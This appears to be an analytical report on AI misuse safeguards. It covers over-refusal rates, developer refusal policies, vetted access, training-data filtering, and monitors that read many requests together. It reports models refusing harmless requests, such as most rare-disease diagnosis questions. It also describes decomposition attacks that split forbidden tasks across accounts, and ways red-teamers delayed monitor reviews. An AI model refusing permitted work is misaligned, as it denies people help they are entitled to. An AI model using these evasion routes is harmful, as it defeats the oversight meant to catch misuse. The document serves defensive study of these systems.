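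Claude Opus 4.7 refused about 21 percent of the harmless questions in Marshall and colleagues' biology test and 76.6 percent of those in Weidener and colleagues' biology test. Questions in the first test were generally short and conceptual, while those in the second asked for detailed help designing proteins. An over-refusal rate therefore means little without a description of the requests.

In Marshall and colleagues' test, refusals by Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 clustered around general questions on risky subjects. Prerequisite questions about a biological hazard would often be questions of this kind. In security, the models most often refused requests for help making systems harder to attack (43.8 percent). They refused no requests about reading activity logs, which share little vocabulary with attacks.

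A model may refuse a question even when the asker has just supplied the information needed to answer it. In *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems*, Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues (2026) gave models abstracts of published medical papers and asked them to answer questions with yes, no or maybe, using only the abstract. Claude Fable 5 refused 20.0 percent of these questions. It also refused 17.4 percent of questions in the style of a medical licensing exam and 99.4 percent of requests to suggest diagnoses for patients with rare diseases. GPT-5 and two earlier Claude models refused almost none in any of the three tests. Okonkwo and colleagues could observe only the replies, so they couldn't establish why Fable 5 refused, but removing the medical role from the instructions made little difference to the diagnostic refusals.

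Refusing more harmless requests doesn't necessarily make a model better at stopping harmful ones. Weidener and colleagues wrote each task in three versions, with proteins of increasing official risk. Claude Opus 4.5 refused 32.9 percent of the lowest-risk versions and all of the highest-risk ones. Opus 4.7 refused 76.6 percent of the lowest-risk versions but couldn't improve on Opus 4.5's rate for the highest-risk ones. Grok 4.20 separated the groups better than any other model, refusing 3.0 percent of the lowest-risk versions and 81.7 percent of the highest-risk ones. Even the highest-risk versions described legitimate research, so refusing them all isn't clearly right.

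A developer can also tighten a safeguard without losing many harmless answers. When Marshall and colleagues retested Gemini 3.1 Pro in July 2026, it refused 73.5 percent of restricted questions, up from 45.5 percent in their first test, while the share of harmless questions it answered had changed by no more than about two percentage points. But the restricted questions asked for risky material directly. A general question that belongs to a harmful project would look more like the harmless ones, which Gemini continued to answer.

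## Developers' written rules: refusing outcomes, topics or levels of detail

Developers have to give their assistants some rule about general questions, even if nobody can judge such questions reliably one at a time. OpenAI's older policy on illicit behaviour based refusals almost entirely on the outcome a prompt sought. As OpenAI describes it, a model refused outright if a prompt sought "advice or instructions" for wrongdoing or too closely resembled such a request. OpenAI still thinks this suited early models such as the first version of GPT-4, but it has since replaced the policy, and Anthropic has tried other rules. Nearly all the figures on how these rules perform come from the companies' tests of their own products.

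### The argument against refusing outcomes

The objection to outcome-keyed refusal runs as follows:

1. The rule applies to one request or reply, and depends on whether that text asks for or contains the forbidden result.
2. The harm comes from combining several replies and acting on them, so no single reply has to contain the result.
3. Honest people send the same requests in the same words.
4. The developer must therefore either let the parts through or refuse honest people.

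The retailer faces this choice whenever someone asks its assistant about ports.

This reasoning is sound, but it applies to any rule for judging requests one at a time, whatever the rule forbids. It also doesn't show how much harm either mistake does. Refusing a question does little harm if hardly any honest people ask it, and answering does little harm if the replies are hard to combine, as they are for a novice baker.

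Developers have tried to escape the conclusion in several ways. Some limit the detail in a reply, since a model can answer a question in part instead of answering it fully or refusing. Others refuse a whole topic, accept that this will affect honest people, and try to make such refusals rare or cheap. A developer can also check who is asking, which may separate honest users from the rest even when their words are identical. Finally, it can remove knowledge from the training data, which challenges an unstated assumption of the argument, that the model knows the parts. (Stateful monitors challenge the premise that a safeguard sees only one request at a time.)

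### Judging how much detail a reply gives

OpenAI's newer policy is based on whether a reply provides what OpenAI calls meaningful facilitation, which means materially lowering the barrier to a harmful action. Step-by-step guidance, troubleshooting, sensitive data and ideas for wrongdoing can all count. A model may describe in broad terms how car thieves commonly work, but it may not give highly actionable help. If someone states a clear intention to do harm, the model should refuse to give even information that the policy would otherwise allow.

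OpenAI trains models to follow this policy by scoring their replies. Each reply gets a safety score s and a helpfulness score h, both between 0 and 1, and the reward is

r = h × s.

A reply can be helpful by doing what the user asked or by offering a useful alternative. Suppose a policy forbids the recipe for a baguette and someone asks for it. With invented scores, four possible replies would earn these rewards:

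| Reply | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| The full recipe | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| The recipe without times or temperatures | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.40 |
| What yeast, resting and steam do | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.60 |
| A bare refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |

Training would push the model towards explaining yeast, resting and steam. But these are prerequisites of the recipe, so the model might volunteer information that an asker would otherwise have to seek out. If the warehouse employee asked for the town, the model might score best by declining to name it but volunteering all three requirements, because OpenAI's graders score a reply using only the prompt and the reply, which wouldn't mention her map.

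In OpenAI's own tests, safe-completion training did better than training to refuse. OpenAI trained two versions of a model that were meant to differ only in their safety training. Human reviewers, who had not seen OpenAI's policy, rated 90 percent of the safe-completion version's replies as safe, compared with 87 percent for the version trained to refuse. They found the safe-completion reply more helpful in 53 percent of comparisons and the other reply more helpful in 30 percent. On 620 prompts related to biological risk, the two versions were about equally safe, and the safe-completion version scored roughly half a point higher for helpfulness on a four-point scale.

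OpenAI also compared GPT-5 with o3, an older model trained to refuse. On prompts that could serve either a good or a bad purpose, GPT-5's replies were safe 9 percentage points more often. Among unsafe replies about biological risk, an automated grader rated the harm as moderate or high in 14.7 percent of GPT-5's replies and 42.7 percent of o3's. The two models differ in many ways besides safety training, so the controlled comparison is better evidence about the method.

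In that comparison, helpfulness rose most on openly malicious prompts, by more than a point. On the helpfulness scale, a bare refusal scores 1, a reply that offers only safety education scores 2, and one with suitable alternatives can score 3. A model can therefore gain a point or two while still refusing, by doing so more constructively.

Limits on detail mostly burden people who need exact information. When someone asked for technical figures for a fireworks display, GPT-5 withheld them and suggested professional standards, manufacturers' data and a licensed technician. An honest display operator would have to look the figures up elsewhere.

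Models trained this way still answer general questions, because the policy deliberately allows high-level help. Brown and colleagues got their uplift from GPT-5, one such model, by asking it smaller questions. OpenAI's method reduces the harm in each reply, but ten replies can each lower a barrier slightly without any one of them lowering it materially.

### Refusing a whole topic

When Anthropic released its model Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it blocked almost all biology queries, restricting a whole subject much as the Atomic Energy Act does. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company did this because its tests indicated that the model could significantly help someone develop a weapon. The alternative was to delay the release by weeks or months while the company refined the safeguards.

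When a classifier detects a restricted biology request, the system sends it to Opus 5, a less capable model, so a blocked user may still get an answer. Opus 5 can presumably explain plenty of general biology, so this fallback withholds little from someone who needs only a few basic facts. The user mainly loses the stronger model's help with choosing among facts, checking a plan and fitting the parts together. If the classifier catches every request on a topic, the service gives no more uplift on that topic than Opus 5 does.

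Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* reported at launch that the safeguards would trigger in fewer than 5 percent of sessions on average. That average covers every kind of user, so a biologist might be blocked in nearly every session while a novelist is never blocked. The safeguards' launch setting may explain some of the refusals Okonkwo and colleagues got when they asked Fable 5 medical questions.

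In August, Anthropic narrowed the restriction. With advice from experts inside and outside the company, it rewrote the classifier's constitution, a set of written rules about what to allow and what to block, and then retrained the classifier. By Anthropic's count, biology requests went to the weaker model about 85 percent less often after the change. Educational questions and everyday questions about symptoms and laboratory results mostly passed. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model, and Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5 wasn't yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

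The line is hard to draw because some of this research requires studying the hazard itself. Anthropic gives the example of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, which scientists developed after isolating components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. A rule against studying how venom harms people would have blocked work on the drug.

Anthropic also deliberately blocks some requests that are very likely harmless, which it calls a safety margin. Many prerequisite questions about biology probably fall within this margin. When the company narrows the margin to help honest users, more of those questions reach the strongest model. Anthropic says it verified that the new classifier still generally flags harmful and dual-use research content, but a series of educational questions might contain no such content. The 85 percent figure measures only the change in blocks, so it doesn't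 show how many of the remaining blocks are mistaken.

Anthropic continued in this direction with Fable 5.2 in November 2026. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Anthropic counted about 40 percent fewer biology blocks and 60 percent fewer cybersecurity blocks than with Fable 5.1, and said the safeguards were as robust as before. The model still blocks most biology research tasks. It also blocks security tasks such as penetration testing (trying to break into a system to find its weaknesses) and writing exploits (programs that take advantage of a flaw).

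Outside these fields, the safeguards seem to reduce performance only slightly. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports that Fable 5.2 scored 74.6 percent on a set of scientific research tasks, while Mythos 5.2, the same model with fewer restrictions, scored 75.3 percent. Anthropic attributes the gap to tasks where the safeguards intervened.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter with a much narrower target. Anthropic trained it to detect content related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A detector that uses the model's internal activity and needs very little compute checks every exchange as the model writes. It passes about 5.5 percent of the traffic to a larger classifier, and the system combines the two scores. The filter evaluates each reply together with the conversation that led to it, because some replies look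 harmless alone.

Anthropic ran this filter on a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, and it flagged 0.05 percent of requests, compared with the 0.38 percent the company had reported for its 2025 version. The improvement looks smaller in the paper's comparison, where the older type of system flagged 0.073 percent and two intermediate designs flagged slightly fewer requests than the final one. The final design's main advantage is that it needs about 3.5 percent of the extra computation the older type required.

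At a refusal rate of 0.05 percent, an assistant that received 10 million requests would refuse 5,000. Suppose that biology and chemistry made up 2 percent of those requests. Even if all 5,000 refusals were mistakes and fell on these subjects, the filter would still pass 97.5 percent of requests about them, so it must let most general questions through.

In security tests of the filter, participants spent about 1,736 hours trying to get detailed answers to eight forbidden questions and found one serious vulnerability. No single method worked for all eight. But an answer counted as harmful only if it earned at least half the score of an answer from a model without safeguards. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a similar rule for the earlier version, under which graders looked for a minimum number of topics in a completion. Someone who learned one of ten topics in each of ten conversations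 might never meet such a threshold and still end up with all ten.

A developer can also use a topic to decide which exchanges to examine rather than which to refuse. Cunningham and colleagues note that OpenAI's first filter checks only whether an exchange concerns biology, and that a classifier requiring more computation then examines the exchanges that do. If the first filter wrongly flags a harmless exchange, the second check uses some extra computation, but the user still gets an answer unless the second classifier is also wrong.

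### Allowing more to vetted users

People who defend computer systems have long complained about these safeguards. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many of them faced high refusal rates across the leading models. OpenAI responded with Daybreak, a programme that gives approved users fewer refusals. Daybreak Blue is for common defensive work such as reviewing code and responding to attacks, and Daybreak Red adds models trained specifically for advanced security research.

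OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) acknowledges that the ordinary safeguards can block legitimate defensive work. It gives the following results for a set of advanced requests, such as developing a chain of exploits:

| Model | Access | Requests completed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Ordinary | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
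| GPT-5.6-Cyber | Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Blue removes the filters around GPT-5.6 Sol, but this barely changed the result because the model itself refuses such requests. OpenAI had to train another model to refuse less. The figures come from OpenAI's internal test and cover only requests that sound dangerous, so they don't show how often an ordinary user gets an answer to a general question about networks.

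With vetted access, what is refused depends on who is asking and what they have permission to do. OpenAI checks users' identities, requires legal declarations, and restricts and monitors their use of the service. Since September 2026, individuals have also needed a hardware security key. These checks provide evidence that a claim in a prompt cannot, so honest defenders no longer depend on the kind of claim that backfired in Campbell and colleagues' study.

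Honest researchers without an organisation behind them are the most likely to lose out. By late November 2026, OpenAI's help page for Daybreak listed Blue as open to individuals and Red as open, with a few exceptions, only to approved businesses and other organisations. Blue no longer reduced refusals on the newest models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, so an independent researcher could pass OpenAI's checks and still face the same safeguards on those models as everyone else.

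In September, when OpenAI first limited the full cybersecurity abilities of GPT-6 Astra to a small group that included the US government, it told Fortune (2026) that it would expand access through Daybreak Blue once it was confident in the model's calibration. Access through Blue has been narrower than that suggested. By late November, Blue users got fewer refusals from Astra only if their organisation also had approval for Red.

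Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* describes Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 as the same model with different levels of safeguards. Anyone can use Fable, while Mythos is available only through programmes for trusted users. Anthropic kept this arrangement for version 5.2, and *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) invites organisations in cybersecurity and biomedical research to apply for Mythos.

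The vetting of applicants has to be good, because Mythos 5.1 is less likely than Opus 5 to stop someone who is wrongly approved. According to Anthropic's system card for the 5.1 models, which reports the company's safety tests, Mythos 5.1 accepts claims of permission that it can't verify somewhat more readily than Opus 5 does, and it cooperates somewhat more readily with misuse.

Vetting is useful for detailed questions from members of a recognisable profession, such as the virologist whom Fable sends to a weaker model. It helps much less with prerequisite questions, because schoolchildren, lorry drivers and anyone curious may ask them, and few of these people would apply for a special account to find out whether a warehouse needs a port. A developer that wants to keep serving them has to answer general questions from unvetted users, who can still combine the replies. The warehouse employee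 would also have passed any check, since she did work for the retailer.

### Leaving knowledge out of the model

A developer can also try to make sure that the model doesn't know the answer, by removing documents on a dangerous subject from the training text before training begins. *Deep Ignorance: Filtering Pretraining Data Builds Tamper-Resistant Safeguards into Open-Weight LLMs* argues for doing this with models that anyone can download. Someone who has downloaded a model can train it further until it stops refusing, but if the model never learned the dangerous information, that person has to find it and train the model on it.

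The developer has to decide which training documents to exclude, and this is difficult because the same facts appear in many forms. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) includes instructions for having a model rewrite a dense scientific document as a lecture or a multiple-choice exam while keeping its technical content. A filter that removed the original article but not the lecture would leave the facts in the training data.

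General knowledge is harder still to remove. If a developer deleted every baguette recipe but kept the books on yeast, resting and steam, the model could still answer prerequisite questions and might work out much of the recipe from them. If the developer deleted those books too, the model couldn't help anyone make brioche. Quist's keystone principle suggests removing only one essential piece as a compromise. But an asker could find that piece elsewhere and paste it into the conversation, or an assistant with web access could look it up.

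Filtering also affects every user in the same way. Anthropic can switch off some safeguards for a verified virologist, but to provide knowledge that a model never acquired, it would have to train the model further or keep a separate one. An honest user may not notice the missing knowledge, because a model that lacks a fact can give a confident wrong answer where another model would have refused.

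Filtering training data could help with a problem the other rules don't address, which is that an asker may already have a capable open model. A developer can do little about this by tightening its own assistant's refusals. If the makers of open models filtered their training data successfully, people would have less information to start with, but the unfiltered models they had already downloaded would keep working.

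### The case for keeping simple refusal

OpenAI and Anthropic still refuse some requests because of the outcomes they could lead to, and for good reasons, though they now use other approaches too. Models trained on safe completions refuse requests that they can't safely answer even in part, Fable 5.2 blocks requests for exploits, and some safeguards remain even for users of Daybreak Red.

Simple refusal rules take little labour or computing power. The retailer needs only one sentence to forbid its assistant to name the town, and a filter with eight place names can enforce most of that rule. Wider rules take more of both. Anthropic spent several weeks rewriting the biology rules for Fable 5 and retraining the classifier, and the 2025 constitutional classifiers increased the model's computation by about 23 percent.

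It is also predictable, at least on paper. Drivers can know in advance that the assistant will discuss ports but won't name the site of a new warehouse. Two careful graders could disagree about whether a reply would materially lower the barrier to harm, because that is a matter of judgement. In practice, models trained to refuse are less consistent than the written rule. OpenAI found that o3 fully answered one version of a technical question but refused another that asked for the same information in slightly more suspicious words.

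Simple refusal stops many direct requests. In its paper on safe completions, OpenAI argues for replacing refusal training but accepts that such training works against openly malicious prompts. In its controlled comparison, the model trained on safe completions was slightly less safe than the refusal-trained one on malicious prompts about illicit acts, though OpenAI thinks the additional failures were probably minor. Someone who acts on impulse may give up after one refusal. The benefit of refusing depends on how many people do this, which these tests didn't measure.

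Without a direct answer, which would arrive complete and in order, a more determined asker has to know which questions to ask, notice when a reply is wrong and fit the pieces together. For a novice who doesn't know what a baguette requires, working out the questions is a large part of learning to bake one.

Software can do some of this work, as the small models did in the experiments by Glukhov and colleagues and by Brown and colleagues. The models' answers were often wrong, but a person using such a tool needs little knowledge of the subject. Simple refusal therefore hinders someone using a tool to narrow down a fact less than it hinders someone trying to learn a practical skill. Using the tool still takes more requests than asking directly, and a developer that keeps records can examine those requests together.

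## Monitors that read many requests together, and their limit

A developer that keeps records can examine one conversation, everything asked from one account, or requests from many accounts. If the warehouse employee starts a new conversation for each question, the developer has to read her account's full history to see the questions together, and if she also splits them among three accounts, it has to compare requests across accounts.

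### One conversation

In 2025, Yueh-Han Chen and colleagues proposed lightweight sequential monitors, which judge each new message together with the conversation before it. They tested the monitors on harmful tasks for AI agents (models that can act through tools such as email), splitting each task into a series of innocent-looking requests. The harmful goal was harder to recognise when unrelated requests came in between.

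Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, turned 582 of those harmful series and 583 harmless ones into full conversations. One language model wrote the agent's replies and invented the output of its tools. Monitors then scored the messages in order. In the last two columns below, each monitor may flag up to 10 percent of harmless conversations. A monitor's first flag is on time if it comes after the agent commits to something harmful and no later than the step that achieves the goal.

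| What the monitor judged | AUC | Harmful conversations flagged | First flag on time |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's current message alone | 0.904 | 78.4% | 33.4% |
| The whole conversation so far | 0.960 | 95.6% | 16.6% |
| The agent's current action, given the whole conversation | 0.952 | 94.3% | 43.3% |
| Passages that a model had picked out of the conversation | 0.953 | 93.2% | 49.5% |

The monitor that judged the whole conversation flagged more harmful conversations than the other three, but its timing was the worst. Almost all its mistimed flags came too early, often at preparatory steps that did no direct harm. The scoring partly explains this, because the monitor often flagged the user's request just before the agent acted on it.

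An early flag can still prevent the harm, but it may also mean that the monitor is reacting to the subject of the conversation. Pramod and colleagues wrote versions of the harmful conversations in which the agent refuses at the point where it would first have acted harmfully. With most of the models they tried, monitors that judged the agent's actions still flagged between 28 and 48 percent of these versions. Such mistakes do little harm if a flag only interrupts the agent, but they matter more if it leads to a suspended account or to a stranger reading the conversation.

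These conversations are easier to judge than the warehouse employee's would be. The agent eventually does the harmful thing itself, so the monitor has an act to find, which may explain why reading only the current message still gave an AUC of 0.904. The employee crosses out towns on a map at home, and no message records it. Pramod and colleagues also warn that their test doesn't measure how well a monitor would do against someone trying to get past it.

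Two other conversation monitors are designed for jailbreaks that build up over several turns. *THRD* (2026) describes one that evaluates each reply after the user has received it and uses the verdict at the next turn, because a single partly helpful reply is seldom a violation. *TRACE* (2026) trains a model to infer the user's intent from the whole dialogue, and includes harmless dialogues on sensitive subjects so that the model learns not to refuse them. Both could notice someone working towards a forbidden output, but the employee never asks for one, and the monitors would start each new conversation with no history.

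### One user's history

In their 2025 study, Brown and colleagues also tried to identify harmful users instead of harmful questions. Their simplest monitor read a user's most recent prompts, up to about a hundred. It worked well when half of those prompts were harmful, but if a user sent enough harmless prompts in between, the harmful ones were no longer among those it read.

They therefore changed the monitor to keep the most suspicious prompts instead of the most recent ones. A classifier scores every prompt the user sends, and the monitor keeps the 30 with the highest scores, however old they are. When a new prompt arrives, a language model reads these prompts from most to least suspicious and labels the user harmful or harmless. A user labelled harmful gets no further answers.

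Brown and colleagues simulated users by drawing between 10 and 400 prompts for each. The smaller judge, a filter they had trained for single prompts, improved only from an AUC of 0.76 to 0.79 when it read the buffer of thirty prompts. Llama-3-70B, a larger general model, was worse than the filter on single prompts but much better at finding a pattern across thirty, improving from 0.71 to 0.86. Mixing in many harmless prompts still raised the false-positive rate considerably for every judge they tried.

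An AUC of 0.86 is also less impressive in a large population. Under the same bell-curve assumption as for single prompts, such a monitor would catch about 21 percent of harmful users while wrongly flagging 1 percent of the rest. Among a million users of whom 100 are harmful, it would flag about 21 harmful users and 10,000 harmless ones. These mistakes are also more serious than with single prompts, because each wrongly flagged user would lose the whole service instead of one answer.

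The buffer is especially weak against prerequisite questions because it selects prompts by how suspicious each one looks on its own. If the employee has asked only 20 questions, all of them fit, and the judge can consider the ones about ports, railways and floods together. If she has asked 400, questions about alarm codes and lorry keys may displace those three before the judge can read them.

Brown and colleagues assume throughout that the provider can trace every prompt to the user who sent it, even across separate conversations. Someone who spreads requests over several accounts leaves a short history in each, and each history may look harmless.

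### Many accounts

A team with the same lead author, Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, built a monitor that compares accounts while people are using them. It handles each new request in four steps:

1. **Score.** A language model reads the request and its conversation and rates how suspicious they are, from 0 to 1.
2. **Embed.** Another model converts the text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that similar texts get similar lists.
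3. **Cluster.** The software compares this list with the average of each existing cluster of requests. The request joins the closest cluster, or starts a new one if none is close enough.
4. **Escalate.** If the request is fairly suspicious, or its cluster has gathered enough suspicious requests, a language model reads the new request alongside the most suspicious earlier ones and decides whether to refuse it.

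Suppose the retailer's monitor refuses any request that scores 0.9 and reviews a cluster once it holds three requests that score at least 0.3 each and at least 1.2 in total. Three accounts ask whether the new warehouse needs a port, a rail link and dry ground, and the questions score 0.4, 0.4 and 0.5. Each score is well below the refusal threshold, but the total is 1.3, so the third question triggers a review. If the accounts ask about warehouses in general and each question scores 0.1, the cluster never qualifies for review, however closely the questions are related, because the method needs at least a weak signal from each request.

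Clustering keeps the monitor fast. If a million earlier conversations are grouped into 1,000 clusters, the software makes 1,000 comparisons for a new request instead of a million. Only about 1 percent of traffic had a noticeable delay, mainly because the last step rarely runs.

For their test, Brown and colleagues used tasks from cybersecurity competitions, which they treated as forbidden. A weaker model divided each task among agents running a stronger model, and none of the agents knew the overall aim. The researchers hid the agents' conversations among harmless ones from coding agents and web tools, with 10 or 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one. They counted a campaign as caught if the monitor refused any of its harmful requests.

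| Harmless conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Campaigns caught | Harmless conversations with a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | One conversation at a time | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 | Across accounts | 81.1% to 87.2% | 2.35% to 3.09% |
| 100 | One conversation at a time | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Across accounts | 65.8% | 1.47% |
| 100 | One conversation at a time | 85.0% | 9.01% |
| 100 | Across accounts | 85.0% | 4.30% |

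The cross-account monitor did better than the standard monitor at both levels of traffic. At the higher level, when both caught 85 percent of campaigns, it disturbed fewer than half as many harmless conversations. It also caught campaigns about 30 percent earlier. In one comparison, the number of harmful steps before detection fell from 37.2 to 25.4. That measure counts a missed campaign at its full length, so some of the improvement comes from missing fewer campaigns.

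According to the paper, the advantage narrows as harmless traffic grows very large, but the table doesn't show this clearly. The gap was 6 to 12 percentage points at the lower level of traffic and about 11 at the higher one. The table does show that large volumes are a problem for both monitors. At 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one (27,200 to 272), a 4.30 percent false-positive rate means refusals in about 1,170 harmless conversations. The ratio for a public assistant would probably be far higher.

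Six people who fully understood how the monitor worked then spent two months trying to defeat it. They found that related requests could fall into neighbouring clusters, which delayed the review, and that ambiguous requests stayed in a cluster's memory too long and caused false alarms. Brown and colleagues revised the design to reduce both problems. The exercise also showed that the monitor catches ordinary jailbreaks, because people who attempt them tend to reuse variants of the same message across accounts.

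Suspicious activity in other sessions made the monitor more likely to flag a request. More activity within the same conversation also helped, but only up to the first few thousand words. Brown and colleagues still say that their monitor doesn't solve the problem, because it depends on the fragments of a task leaving enough related traces.

### Questions that belong together but look different

Embeddings usually group texts by subject, so they tend to separate questions about ports, railways and floods even when the questions serve the same purpose. Liao and colleagues retrained a small embedding model on sets of questions from the same task so that it would group questions by purpose. For each new question, their system retrieves the closest earlier ones from a store that covers many sessions, and a language model judges the new and earlier questions together.

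On reworded questions, the retrained model placed 65 percent of the related questions among its first ten results, compared with 59 percent for the best alternative, a model more than 25 times as large. Llama-3.1-8B, acting as the judge, recognised 50 percent of the questions from harmful tasks when it also read one retrieved question, and 77 percent when it read five.

However, the same judge still made mistakes when questions were grouped correctly. When Liao and colleagues gave it five questions known to come from the same task, it recognised 78 percent of the questions from harmful tasks and let the rest through.

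Finding related questions is also harder when other people ask similar ones. Liao and colleagues hid their test questions among 50,000 messages from real users, and the top result came from the right task 96 percent of the time. When they added five similar questions from other tasks for each test question, the figure fell to 77 percent. After they also added 24 more tasks, the models they compared ranked a question from the right task first for 51 to 62 percent of questions from harmful tasks and 88 to 96 percent of questions from harmless ones.

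At the retailer, trainees ask questions similar to the employee's. Stored requests for poems and holiday plans would hardly interfere with a search for the employee's other questions, but questions from fifty trainees about ports and floods would. If the system groups a trainee's question with two of the employee's, it may classify the trainee as looking for the secret town. Liao and colleagues warn that combining unrelated questions in this way could lead to refusals for harmless users, and they offer the method as a way to select cases for review, not as a complete defence.

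### Two explanations for the same records

Better software could reduce all these errors but wouldn't eliminate one kind. In *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out that earlier monitors succeed when they can see all the requests whose answers someone combines. Their paper examines what happens when that person spreads the requests across accounts the developer can't link.

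Suppose three new accounts each ask the retailer's assistant one question, about ports, railways and floods respectively. In one case, the employee opened all three accounts and will combine the replies. In the other, the accounts belong to three trainees who will never meet. The wording, timing, account details and order of the questions are the same in both cases. A monitor has to base its decision on those records, so it must make the same decision in both. If it allows all three answers, the employee finds the town in the first case and nobody finds it in the second.

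Sun and colleagues prove this for any monitor whose information comes only from the service's own records, no matter how much computing power it has or how well it interprets each question. Processing those records further doesn't help, because the resulting embeddings, suspicion scores, draft replies and internal model activity would be identical in the two worlds.

Despite the proof, a developer may still be able to make a good guess. If people who combine answers usually open their accounts within the same minute and trainees rarely do, timing is useful evidence, and Sun and colleagues allow a monitor to use it. They prove that the records alone can't establish whether people are combining answers. In practice, a monitor's accuracy depends on how much attackers' requests resemble everyone else's.

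### The price of refusing without knowing

Sun and colleagues calculate how many harmless requests must be refused in the hardest case, in which nothing visible distinguishes the attacker's requests from harmless requests for the same information. Suppose that in one month 40 trainees ask about ports, 25 about railways and 10 about floods, and that the employee asks each question once from an account that looks like any of theirs. To be sure of stopping her, the retailer must refuse one of the three questions to everybody. Refusing the question about floods affects the fewest trainees, 10.

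If the retailer is willing to refuse only five trainees a month on average, it can toss a coin at the start of each month and refuse every question about floods if it lands heads. The employee then succeeds half the time. In general, the lowest success rate that any monitor can achieve is

success = max(0, 1 − B/D),

where B is the average number of harmless requests for the needed pieces that the monitor refuses during one campaign. To find D, take each forbidden task, find the piece of it that the fewest harmless users ask for, and count those users' requests. D is the sum of these counts over all the tasks. Here there is one task, so D is 10. With B = 5 the success rate is 50 percent, and with B = 1 it is 90 percent.

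Sun and colleagues built a collection of 91 forbidden programming tasks that need 365 separate pieces of code. If one harmless user asks for each piece, stopping a task means blocking one harmless request, so D is 91 and full protection blocks 24.9 percent of the 365 harmless requests. If the developer will block only 1 percent of them, or 3.65 on average, the attacker succeeds 96 percent of the time. The team also collected 11,393 actual requests for the same pieces, and with those, full protection blocks 1,998 harmless requests, or 17.5 percent.

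These percentages cover only requests for the needed pieces. If such requests made up one in 1,000 of an assistant's harmless requests, blocking 24.9 percent of them would block about 0.025 percent of all harmless requests. That is half the rate at which Anthropic's narrow weapons filter flagged real requests. A developer might well accept this to protect against a short list of severe outcomes that depend on specialised pieces. Blocking requests for general prerequisites, such as what yeast does, would be much less acceptable, because many people ask about them and a long list of forbidden tasks would involve many of them.

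The formula holds under these assumptions:

- The attacker fixes a plan in advance and gets one attempt at each piece.
- The attacker needs every piece and can get them only from the assistant.
- No request supplies a piece for more than one task.
- Nothing the developer can observe distinguishes the attacker's request from harmless ones for the same piece.

Some of these make the developer's position look better than it is. The warehouse employee, for example, could make do with two replies or find the third in a handbook. If people can also try again after a refusal, they get another chance with each attempt and can learn from the refusals what the monitor blocks. A developer can avoid this only by refusing at least one necessary piece to everybody, every time. That amounts to Quist's keystone principle, which also denies the piece to people who need it for something else.

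The other two assumptions make the developer's position look worse than it is. If several tasks share a piece, a single refusal can disrupt all of them. If attackers write differently from other users, or ask at different times, the developer can direct more of the refusals at them.

### When harmless users are recognisable

The developer can do much better when harmless users return through accounts it knows. Suppose all the trainees use a training account with a months-long history of the same questions, while the employee opens a new account for each question. The retailer can keep answering the training account and refuse the question about floods from unknown accounts, so nearly every trainee still gets an answer.

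Full protection had required mistakenly refusing 17.5 percent of the 11,393 harmless requests, and this arrangement reduced that to about 0.8 percent. The familiar accounts supplied the missing information, so the monitor didn't need to understand the questions any better. But the benefit mostly disappears when the attacker can make many attempts. If the developer limits mistaken refusals to 1 percent, the attacker succeeds 37 percent of the time with two attempts at each piece and 92 percent with sixteen. The arrangement also causes mistaken refusals for new employees, because their accounts look just like the attacker's.

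In the team's own tests, no policy gave robust protection while blocking at most 1 percent of harmless requests for the same pieces and 0.5 percent of unrelated requests. The monitors that used a language model as judge all used the same small model, with 2 billion parameters, so a better judge would probably have recognised more of the pieces. But the main difficulty was separating the attacker's requests from harmless requests for the same pieces. Five of the eight scoring methods separated requests for the pieces from unrelated traffic with an AUC of about 0.97 or higher, but they did little better than chance at telling the attacker's requests from the harmless ones once the team had removed a stray phrase that marked the latter.

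This result is compatible with the success of the cross-account monitor because the two studies used different harmless traffic. Brown and colleagues hid their campaigns among ordinary coding and web conversations, which they had not chosen to match the parts of the forbidden tasks. Sun and colleagues made sure that many harmless users wanted exactly what the attacker wanted. Real traffic will fall between the two. It may resemble Brown and colleagues' traffic for rare, specialised steps, and a monitor that compares accounts could be useful there. Prerequisite questions are closer to the traffic Sun and colleagues used, because so many people have ordinary reasons to ask them.

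Both studies also used synthetic campaigns. Sun and colleagues note that public data don't show who shares answers or which accounts belong together, so nobody outside the companies can say how common this kind of misuse is.

### Evidence from outside the records

A developer can do better by learning something the request records don't contain, or by controlling what people do with the answers. Sun and colleagues list several ways to do this, including verified identity, payment, narrower permissions and restricted tools.

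Verifying identity most directly addresses the use of multiple accounts. If everyone has to prove who they are and may hold only one account, the employee's three questions arrive under one name, and a monitor that checks one user at a time can examine them together. But a verified identity doesn't reveal why someone is asking, and a trainee may ask the same three questions under her own name. It also doesn't show whether two verified people share their answers, as requesters could have done in *Taylor*.

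Identity checks exclude people who lack the right documents, and they may discourage people with good reasons to stay anonymous, such as someone who wants advice about an illness or a violent partner. A privacy-preserving credential could help by proving that an account belongs to a distinct person without revealing who it is. It would limit how many accounts a person can open, though someone could still borrow or buy another person's credential.

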